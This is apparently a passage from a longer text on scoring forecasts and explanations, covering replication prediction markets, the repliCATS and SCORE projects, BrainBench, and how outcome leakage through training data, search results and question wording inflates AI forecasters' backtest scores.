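A scientific study that has not yet collected its data can supply a temporal holdout, and the rules for settling the answer are often clearer than for a war or an election. Such a study might test a claim that Pearson, Fraser and colleagues use as an example in *Eliciting group judgements about replicability*, that people solve more moderately difficult logic problems when the text is in a font that is hard to read. Suppose a laboratory plans to repeat the original experiment. Before testing anyone, the researchers choose the problems, fonts, number of participants and statistical test, and file this plan in a public registry that records the date. Forecasters then write down how likely the effect is to appear again, and why. One argues that an awkward font makes people slow down and think. Another argues that the original experiment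 was too small and its result was luck. Readers rate both explanations before the laboratory collects its data.

Projects that repeat published studies usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect is statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme if there were no real effect, is below 5%. Organisers can use this same rule for hundreds of claims, which avoids most of the disputes over wording that arise with questions about events such as ceasefires and halftime shows.

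### Predictions by authors and by outsiders

In preregistration, researchers usually record their predictions or analysis plans before they see a study's results. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) did this for a study of forecasting, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They predicted that people with research training would forecast replications more accurately than undergraduates, because they had spent years judging research and getting feedback from supervisors and referees. The 98 experienced participants turned out to be about as accurate as the 88 undergraduates. Because the prediction was preregistered, the researchers could not claim afterwards that they had expected this result. They suggest some reasons for it, such as that hardly anyone could be an expert on all the topics, but they thought of these after learning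 the outcome, so the reasons still need to be tested separately.

An author's preregistration is still a poor test of an explanation. Authors tend to predict a direction without a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. They also run the study and can unintentionally influence its result. Even the registration date can be misleading. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) registered their plan for *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* after collecting the data, but this mattered less than the fact that the colleague who wrote the plan had not seen the data.

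Outsiders have less influence over the result, and researchers can ask many of them for forecasts. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and academics with more citations or higher rank did no better than the rest. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website, now lets researchers collect such forecasts before their results are known.

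Outside forecasters may already have heard about the study. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* asked 170 decision scientists to predict how accurately people could describe the way they made choices, and excluded 23 who already knew of the task. Forecasters may also judge the authors' reputation rather than the experiment. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* describes a survey in which 69 people forecast replications of biomedical experiments. They could see the authors, affiliations and journal for only a random half of the experiments. An organiser could test explanations in a similar way, by hiding the writer's name from half the readers.

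### Markets on replications

In a prediction market on replications, traders buy contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price is a crowd forecast. Researchers have run such markets, usually alongside simple surveys, for several replication projects. The table shows how often the forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The figures come from Wintle and colleagues for the first four projects and from Marcoci and colleagues for the last.

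| Findings | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 71% | 58% |
| Laboratory economics | 61% | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 75% | 67% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 69% | 72% |

Across the 103 findings in the first four projects, the markets were right 73% of the time and their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. This record is far better than that of advance ratings in forecasting tournaments, although market prices combine many people's knowledge. Markets did worse on less familiar questions. Both markets and surveys were right half the time on 22 tests of whether established theories held in new settings. In a survey about five cancer studies in mice, most expert forecasts predicted that the studies would replicate, but none did.

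A baseline for these percentages is the accuracy of predicting that every finding will replicate. In the economics project, that prediction would have been right 61% of the time, the same as both the market and the survey. In the COVID-19 project, it would have been right 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 findings with adequate replications held up. The individual judgments of experienced participants in that project were right 61% of the time, and those of undergraduates 69%.

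Marcoci and colleagues also report a measure of accuracy that rewards overconfidence. It is one minus the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a share $p$ of findings replicate and a forecaster always states $f$, her average accuracy is

$$pf + (1-p)(1-f)$$

When $p$ is above one half, this is highest at $f = 1$. Someone who was certain that every COVID-19 finding would replicate would have scored 0.66, more than the experienced participants (0.57), the undergraduates (0.58) or the final market prices (0.61). The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. It gives the same person 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

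The organisers used a rule of thumb to set the market's starting price for each finding at 0.8 if the original study's p-value was at most 0.001, 0.4 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.3 if it was higher. These starting prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the findings, compared with 69% for the final prices. The difference is only two findings out of 29, so trading may not have made the predictions worse, but there is no sign that it improved them. An explanation of why a finding will replicate therefore has to predict better than this simple rule.

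Forecasters in this project also agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the results. Across all 100 claims, the experienced participants' forecasts correlated at 0.68 with market prices, although a separate team had run the market. On the 29 claims with results, their forecasts correlated at 0.25 with the outcomes, which is too weak to rule out chance. Social scientists seem to share expectations about which findings are solid, and readers from the same field would probably favour explanations that match those expectations. An organiser can use the market price to measure these shared expectations and subtract them.

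In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description alone and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. An explanation that only appeals to what sounds plausible could therefore predict results better than chance. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude that markets can predict replication outcomes to some extent, but that running the replications is much more informative.

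### Written reasons in repliCATS

Most of these markets and surveys collected only numbers, but the repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science), based at the University of Melbourne, also collected reasons. Participants work in small groups. Each person first reads a claim alone, estimates the probability that it will replicate, and can write down why. The group then sees everyone's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms and discusses them. Finally, each person makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

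Wintle and colleagues report the project's pilot, in which five groups of five people each assessed the same 25 claims. The average of their estimates was on the right side of 50% for 21 claims (84%). Discussion seemed to help. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome, 121 moved away and 250 stayed the same, and the average Brier score fell by 0.03. People saw one another's probabilities along with the reasons, as did the groups of language models in the previous section, so it is hard to say how much the reasons contributed.

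Three analysts sorted the written reasons into categories such as sample size, effect size and the reputation of the journal or field. People who gave more distinct kinds of reasons were somewhat more accurate. The number of kinds explained 17% of the variation in accuracy among the 25 people, a correlation of about 0.41. This is close to the correlation of 0.40 in ACE between forecasters' average ratings and their accuracy. With only 25 people, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.69. Wintle and colleagues did not preregister this analysis and call it exploratory.

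Counting reasons also ignores their content. More accurate participants mentioned effect size more often, but people used it to argue in opposite directions. One participant was "mostly swayed by how strong the effect is", while another thought a huge effect was unrealistic because students would already have noticed such a good way to study. Each comment counts as one mention of effect size. The comments were also brief, with a median of 22 words on the main question, so some participants who gave few reasons may have had others in mind.

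The replications had already been published, so the pilot was not a true temporal holdout. The organisers left out ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who knew an answer to stay out of the discussion. Even so, 22 comments suggested that the people who wrote them might have known the outcome. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) advise caution about the 84% for this reason and because most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers.

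Forecasts made when no answers had been published were less accurate. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, which used the repliCATS method, the people collecting the forecasts did not know the replication results. After discussion, accuracy rose from about 67% to 69% among undergraduates and fell from about 64% to 61% among experienced participants.

### What SCORE found in 2026

The largest test so far came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Two teams, repliCATS and a market project called Replication Markets, forecast whether 3,000 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compare the forecasts with 37 replications.

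Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two papers. These figures are medians, because the teams had several ways of turning judgments into a forecast. Given one paper that replicated and one that did not, each team gave the higher forecast to the one that replicated about 76% of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but those are for the best-performing measures. The accuracy of repliCATS ranged from 59% to 78%, and picking the top figure after seeing the outcomes relies on hindsight.

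None of these results show whether readers can recognise a good explanation. In repliCATS, people wrote reasons and their groups read them, but Wintle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasoning. The pilot's data files have a field for votes on the written reasons, but the published analysis doesn't use it. *aggreCAT datasets* describes how the project's software can give more weight to forecasters who offer more distinct reasons, but that again measures the number of reasons, not their quality.

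Researchers could now carry out the missing step without waiting for new studies. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes a public dataset of forecasts for 4,000 claims, with participants' written reasons. Researchers could ask readers who don't know how the replications turned out to rate these reasons, then compare the ratings with the results. They would need to record what each reader expected beforehand and hide the original forecasts. Only a small share of the 4,000 claims have replication results, so the many explanations would cover few separate questions.

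Reanalysing the original data could also test forecasters' reasons more directly. Suppose a forecaster expects a finding not to replicate because its authors chose an analysis that favoured it. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, and 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion. If reanalysis supports a paper's result but the result fails to replicate, the forecaster predicted the failure correctly but probably gave the wrong reason.

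### When an effect is real but the replication fails

A replication can fail even if the original claim is true. Let $\delta$ be the true size of an effect and $s$ the standard error of the replication's estimate, meaning the typical error due to chance. The probability that the replication succeeds is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance.

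In the COVID-19 project, replications that collected new data first aimed for a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect 75% as large as the original. If a replication failed, the researchers planned to collect more data, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. If the effect were real but only 40% as large as reported, a replication would have about a 41% chance of success with the first sample and about a 74% chance with the larger one. An explanation of why the effect exists is equally right in both cases, but its recorded outcome depends heavily on sample size.

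The threshold also separates results that are similar in substance. One COVID-19 replication found an effect about a tenth as large as the original and counted as a failure because its p-value was 0.07. Another found an effect less than a fifth as large but counted as a success because its p-value was 0.003. A forecaster who had argued that both original effects were greatly exaggerated would have been right twice, but she would get credit for only one on the yes-or-no question.

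The results would differ under other definitions of success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 definitions to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecaster who gives every finding a 70% chance would have an expected Brier score of 0.19 under the most lenient definition and 0.38 under the strictest, even though her opinion of the research is the same.

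Asking forecasters to predict the size of the effect would avoid the threshold. They could give a low, middle and high value, as they did in the Team Dynamics experiment, and organisers could score those values against the replication's estimate. The estimate would still contain noise, but a forecast would score about the same whether the replication narrowly passed or narrowly missed the threshold.

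Forecasters also need to know exactly what the replication will involve. Marcoci and colleagues asked about direct replications, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing data from another source instead of repeating the data collection. After discussion, groups of experienced participants were right about 72% of the replications with new data and 54% of the others. Some of their errors may therefore have come from predicting the result of a different kind of replication from the one that was run.

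### What gets published

Journals' preference for positive results affects both the questions and the people who answer them. Suppose a true effect equals the standard error of the studies that look for it. About 17% of those studies will find a significant effect in the right direction. If journals publish only those, the published estimates will average about 2.5 times the true effect, because only overestimates reach significance.

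SCORE's results look similar. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The median effect was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). They note that some decline was to be expected because they replicated only positive results. Differences between the original and new settings may explain some of the rest.

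A forecaster who learned her field from journals will therefore tend to expect effects that are too large. Her readers may find her explanation convincing because they learned from the same journals. Replications are useful partly because they can contradict what the whole field expects. About half of the 164 papers failed to replicate by the usual definition, so a writer who defended all of them would have been wrong that often.

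Replication projects are also selective, because someone has to volunteer to repeat each study. In the COVID-19 project, researchers chose claims to match their expertise and availability, and they replicated 35 of the 100. If studies that are easy to repeat are also more reliable, forecasts that are accurate for them may be less accurate for the rest. New experiments avoid publication bias only if the researchers report every result, including the uninteresting ones. An organiser who collects forecasts for twenty experiments and later finds results for twelve can't assume that the other eight would have had similar results.

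### BrainBench

Language models can also predict research results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test, BrainBench, in which people and models chose between two versions of an abstract, the short summary at the start of a paper. The 200 original abstracts were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but substantially changing the result.

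The 15 models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Galactica, picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time. They were right 66.2% of the time on items where their self-rated expertise was in the top 20%.

Nobody asked the models for an answer in words. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

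$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word fragments, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the $i$th one given those before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. BrainBench therefore collected choices and a measure of confidence, but no explanations.

It also compared individual experts with models trained on far more text than anyone could read. The experts gave 1,011 answers, about five for each abstract. If five experts each had an independent 63.4% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. That would close over half the gap between the experts and the models, but experts often find the same items hard, so a real vote would probably help less.

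BrainBench is a doubtful temporal holdout because its results were already in print. An expert might have read them, and they might have been in a model's training data. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing a model's perplexity on a text with how well ordinary compression software could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

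The check could easily miss an abstract that had appeared once in a model's training data, because for models with a known training set, it gave largely overlapping results for scientific articles inside and outside the set. Luo and colleagues suspect that models learn general patterns from such articles rather than memorise them. Two other results are more reassuring. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which were less likely to have appeared online before training ended. A model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test material excluded, also beat the human experts.

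Even if no model had seen the answers, a model might succeed by mirroring the field, choosing whichever result sounds more typical of it. Journals tend to publish results that fit an accepted story, so typical results would often be the real ones. There is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which models just reproduce the experts' expectations. The items that were difficult for models were mostly not the ones that were difficult for people, with an average correlation of only 0.15. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.75, so the models had expectations in common, whatever these were.

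Models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods. But researchers write the background of a real abstract after they know the result. They may introduce the idea that their data supported, which would give away part of the answer without any memorisation. A forecaster who reads a plan registered before the experiment gets no such hint.

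### Language models and new data

More recent work has tested automated forecasts on replications and new experiments. SCORE included three automated systems for predicting replications, one of which was a market with bots as traders. According to the Center for Open Science, none was consistently effective, and the evidence that machines can forecast replications is now weaker than earlier studies suggested. SCORE began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

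Comparisons between models and people also depend on whether people's predictions are pooled. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports a preregistered comparison of machine predictions with those of academic experts and lay people. It compares individuals first, and then the median prediction of each group, which combines its members' knowledge. BrainBench would have been a fairer comparison if it had also pooled people's predictions.

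The strongest protection against memorisation is to have a model predict data that nobody has collected yet. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that ran psychology experiments with human participants and had to register its hypotheses before it received the data. In a study of visual working memory, two of its five hypotheses got partial support and the other three got none. Its predictions often failed in the other two studies as well. The researchers take these results as evidence that the system was not skewing its analysis to confirm its expectations.

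It is harder to judge whether the system forecasts badly, because its hypotheses came without probabilities. Two partial successes out of five would roughly match a forecast of 40% for each hypothesis, but a forecast of 90% for each would have been badly overconfident. The system could state a probability for each hypothesis and write a case for and against it with almost no extra work, and readers could rate both cases before data collection began.

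## Events after a model's training cutoff

A backtest is a test on past events that restricts the forecaster to what was known at an earlier date. For example, in June an organiser can ask a language model with a January training cutoff whether a ceasefire will last until the end of April, and score the answer the same day. This saves months of waiting, but the test fails if the forecaster has any way of learning the answer.

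### Who knows the answer

Hindsight can affect the model that writes an explanation, the model that rates it, and any person who reads it. Suppose a truce collapsed on 10 April. A model with a January cutoff can't have learned this in training. A newer model with a May cutoff could have, so hindsight may affect its rating even if the first model wrote the explanation without it. A person who reads the explanation in June has probably seen the news, whatever the first model's cutoff.

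Human readers in a backtest may therefore already know the outcome, which is the problem that advance ratings were meant to solve. Telling them to ignore it is unlikely to help, since Fischhoff's students still gave the known ending too high a probability when they tried to ignore it. An organiser can have models do the rating instead, or choose events that few people followed and ask each reader what they have heard. For a famous event, the organiser needs ratings collected before the news. The Team Dynamics experiment had such ratings, and its questions also resolved long after GPT-4o's stated cutoff.

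An organiser could also estimate how much knowing the outcome biases readers' ratings. Half the readers would rate the explanations in March, before the outcome is known, and a similar group would rate the same ones in June, afterwards. The organiser would then compare the two groups' ratings.

For models, the danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches a writer or rater who should not have it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through training data from leakage through what the model reads during the test.

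### Cutoffs and release dates

Companies publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but the model may still know some later facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training. Companies then train models further on people's preferences between answers, and this data can contain newer facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

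Asking a model what it knows is a poor way to check its training cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and answered that it did not know about later events. When Paleka and colleagues then told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that President Biden had met Xi Jinping on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. This answer may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Even so, the model's earlier answer was not evidence that it lacked the information.

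The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message, can also give a model facts from after its cutoff. A system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Any backtest of the app on the 2024 election using that prompt would have included the answer.

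The release date is a safer bound than the stated cutoff. A model can't have been trained on news from after its release unless the company later changed its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and most companies give the model a new version name when they do that. A model with a January cutoff and a June release might have been trained on reports of a collapse in April, but not of one in July. The organiser still has to check the system prompt for later news and switch off web search.

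Using only events after a model's release date, instead of its stated cutoff, leaves fewer questions. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so the stricter rule excludes fewer events, but companies also replace their models faster. An organiser testing a current model may have only a few months of events to use, nearly all of them short-term. For older models, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff is a reasonable compromise, though it relies on a guess about how far off the stated date is.

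### Search results from the future

Forecasting systems usually search the web, and researchers often backtest them by asking the search engine for pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this date limit keeps out later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, set the limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

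| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

The model's scores matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. So the exact percentages are uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

Some pages leaked later information because their owners had updated them. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Another result was a 2016 article beside a list of related stories, which mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages carried the wrong date. One gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

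In the least obvious leak, the absence of an event revealed the answer. One question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked pages on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave the answer. The forecaster was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose training cutoff came before the questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong evidence or the answer. In real systems, leaked pages would be mixed in with many others, so the effect might be smaller.

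If leakage improved the Brier scores on 41% of the questions in a backtest by 0.134 and left the rest unchanged, the average score would improve by 0.055. On ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, the best language model of 2025 was only 0.02 behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Leakage could therefore easily hide the difference between an ordinary forecaster and an excellent one.

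Removing every page that mentions later events helps, but it introduces another bias. Suppose a newspaper confidently predicted in February that the truce would last, then added a note in April about its collapse. The filter would discard the article, but a forecaster working in March would have read the prediction and perhaps believed it. In the backtest, the model would avoid a mistake that people at the time could have made.

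A search engine's ranking can leak information even when every page really is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and found US politics near the top. The date became strongly associated with US politics only in January 2021, when a crowd attacked the Capitol. This may be the hardest leak to detect in explanations. A search made in June about the ceasefire may rank old articles about the militia above old articles about ammunition because people have since read the militia articles more. An explanation based on those results would contain only facts known in March, but hindsight would have influenced which facts it included.

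Saving copies of pages before the questions resolve prevents later edits from revealing the outcomes. The search ranking can still reveal them if a present-day search engine chooses which saved pages to show.

### Questions that give away their answers

A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036, and says the question has already resolved. The answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

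Even these small shares can noticeably change a forecaster's average, because she can get a perfect score of zero on such questions. If she would otherwise average 0.16 and scores zero on a tenth of the questions, her average falls to 0.144. That improvement of 0.016 is about what Bastani and colleagues estimate the best language models gained on ForecastBench in a year.

Organisers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date. The ceasefire question meets this condition on 1 May but not on 15 April, when the truce could already have failed but could not yet have lasted until the end of the month.

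A related fault is that questions written from news articles after the event can give away their answers. Journalists report what happened much more often than what didn't, and a question based on an article tends to include its details. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is "yes".

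Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues give away by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from that dataset. The model had no access to news and could not have learned the outcomes. The main text gives its accuracy as above 80% on yes-or-no questions, but the appendix gives it as up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. Either figure would show that the wording reveals a great deal about the answers. DeBERTa was right only 55% of the time on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting platform.

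People who build forecasting datasets from news articles can add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way, but the questions often remain too specific. Gaps in news coverage also leave some questions out. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a program that uses later articles is unlikely to generate a question about the company's revenue for the third quarter of that year. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the answer would have been zero.

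These clues also distort ratings of explanations. A reader who notices the odd detail about Omira Street will expect a "yes" and may prefer any explanation that argues for one. An organiser can measure this with a separate group who see only the questions.

### Measuring how much a score owes to leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that it memorised the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can't establish whether leakage occurred. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models had better crowd-relative scores on the earlier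 half, by 0.044 to 0.061, although none could have memorised the outcomes.

Scores probably fall after the cutoff because models legitimately know more about the world close to that date. A model trained until January knows more about the political situation in February than in October. Leakage also makes scores fall after the cutoff, so we can't tell from the fall alone which is responsible.

Let $m$ be a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff, and $B$ the improvement due to leakage. Its honest score would be

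$$m + B$$

but the backtest reveals only $m$. If $m$ is 0.10, then $B$ could be anything from 0 to 0.90, and adding more questions does not narrow the range. Zhang and Stadie prove this formally and propose two ways to bring in the missing information.

One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's scores on events just before and just after its training cutoff. Legitimate background knowledge should become less useful gradually, while memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening in the scores at that date suggests leakage. This method estimates leakage only for events close to the cutoff, and a wrong cutoff date or a slow build-up of news can make the change harder to see.

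The other method uses a second, "clean" model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the Brier score of the model under test worsens by 0.06 between the earlier and later events, from 0.12 to 0.18, while the clean model's worsens by 0.04, from 0.17 to 0.21. If recency affects both models equally, the extra 0.02 is leakage, and the adjusted score for the earlier events is $0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14$. That assumption is the method's weak point. When Zhang and Stadie tested one recent system using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, they estimated leakage of 0.055, but they found no significant leakage with a better-matched model.

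They also worked out where leakage should have the largest effect. Suppose a model's honest forecast is $h$, the outcome is $Y$, and a partial memory moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. The Brier score is then

$$(1-w)^2(h-Y)^2$$

Moving a forecast halfway toward the actual outcome removes 75% of its squared error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%. The absolute reduction is largest when the honest forecast was badly wrong.

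Leakage can make an unremarkable writer look very good. The mirroring writer in the earlier example copied the crowd's 80% on 100 questions and had a crowd-relative score of zero. Suppose a model does the same but retains a faint trace of the outcomes, with $w = 0.3$. Its forecasts are 86% on the 80 expected outcomes and 56% on the 20 surprises. Its average Brier score is 0.078, so its crowd-relative score is 0.082, higher than the 0.073 of the analyst who understood the surprises. Four-fifths of the gain comes from the 20 surprises, even though the model still picked the wrong side on all of them. Subtracting the crowd forecast doesn't protect against leakage, because the crowd didn't have the leaked information.

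Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, including news-style documents related to 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy gained nothing on questions for which it had seen no documents, about 0.01 after one document per question, and 0.063 after 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the general pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

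None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 did show one, of 0.078, when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time. The test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, which is several times the gap between the best model of 2025 and the superforecasters, so the other models could have had jumps that it missed.

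### Dating every claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) checks individual explanations for reliance on later information, which an adjusted average does not show. The software splits each explanation into single claims, then searches for when the public could first have known each one. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting.

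Some leaked claims hardly affect a forecast, so the software also estimates each claim's influence using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Suppose a rationale about the ceasefire claims that both armies are short of ammunition (known in February) and that the monitors left on 9 April. A model estimates the chance of collapse at 50% without either claim, 40% with only the first, 80% with only the second, and 75% with both.

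The ammunition claim lowers the forecast by 10 points if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, for an average of −7.5. The claim about the monitors raises it by 30 or 35, for an average of 32.5. If $\phi_i$ is the influence of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leaked share of the reasoning is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} = \frac{32.5}{7.5 + 32.5} \approx 81\%$$

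A simple count would have said 50%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before the models' cutoffs and 827 after. The table gives the lowest and highest leaked shares among the three models.

| What the model could do | Resolved before cutoff | Resolved after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search, told to use only earlier information | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
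| Date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Date-filtered search, with claims checked | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

Without search, the models could not leak the outcomes of the newer questions, and the measured share of leaked claims was close to zero. The few claims counted as leaks were invented and happened to carry later dates. With search, the share rose to about a sixth on those questions, so a training cutoff does little to prevent leakage if the model can search the web afterwards.

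In the version with checking, the software rejects leaked claims, searches again for legitimate evidence, and makes a final forecast using only the claims that passed. The checking made Brier scores on the older questions worse by 0.003 to 0.015 compared with search alone.

Checking reduced accuracy much more on some subjects than on others. In one task, Qwen3.5 ranked groups of five stocks by their returns over the following six months, as if on 1 December 2019, before anyone knew about COVID-19. With date-filtered search, the leaked share was 73%, and the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about 0.45. With checking, the share fell to 12% and the correlation to about 0.23. On US Supreme Court cases, the leaked share fell from 33% to 6%, but the Brier score worsened by only 0.017, probably because older rulings already contain most of the useful evidence.

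Zhang and colleagues treat the loss in the stock task as a correction of an inflated score. Most of the loss probably is a correction, but the checks may also discard some legitimate evidence. For example, if a claim is dated only "2023", the software treats it as unknown until 31 December of that year.

A more serious limitation is that the method checks only what the explanation states. A model that retained some information about the truce's collapse from training could write about the militia and the April election, both public knowledge in March. Every claim would pass, and the explanation would look unusually perceptive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks block leaked information without removing it from the model. Dating an explanation's claims can therefore reveal contamination, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use leaked information.

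### When agreement with the crowd is copying

A model's training data may include people's forecasts of an event even when it doesn't include the outcome. Many questions stay open for years, and people discuss them online throughout. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023. A model trained in 2024 could have learned both their probabilities and their arguments from data that didn't include the result.

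ForecastBench shows how readily models use market forecasts. In one version of the test, the model's instructions include a recent market price for questions taken from prediction platforms. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on these questions, ahead of several newer ones.

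The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates how well a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 when they weren't shown the price and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments mostly made their forecasts worse. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to doing so were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster.

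People also copy market prices. The superforecasters saw the same prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree.

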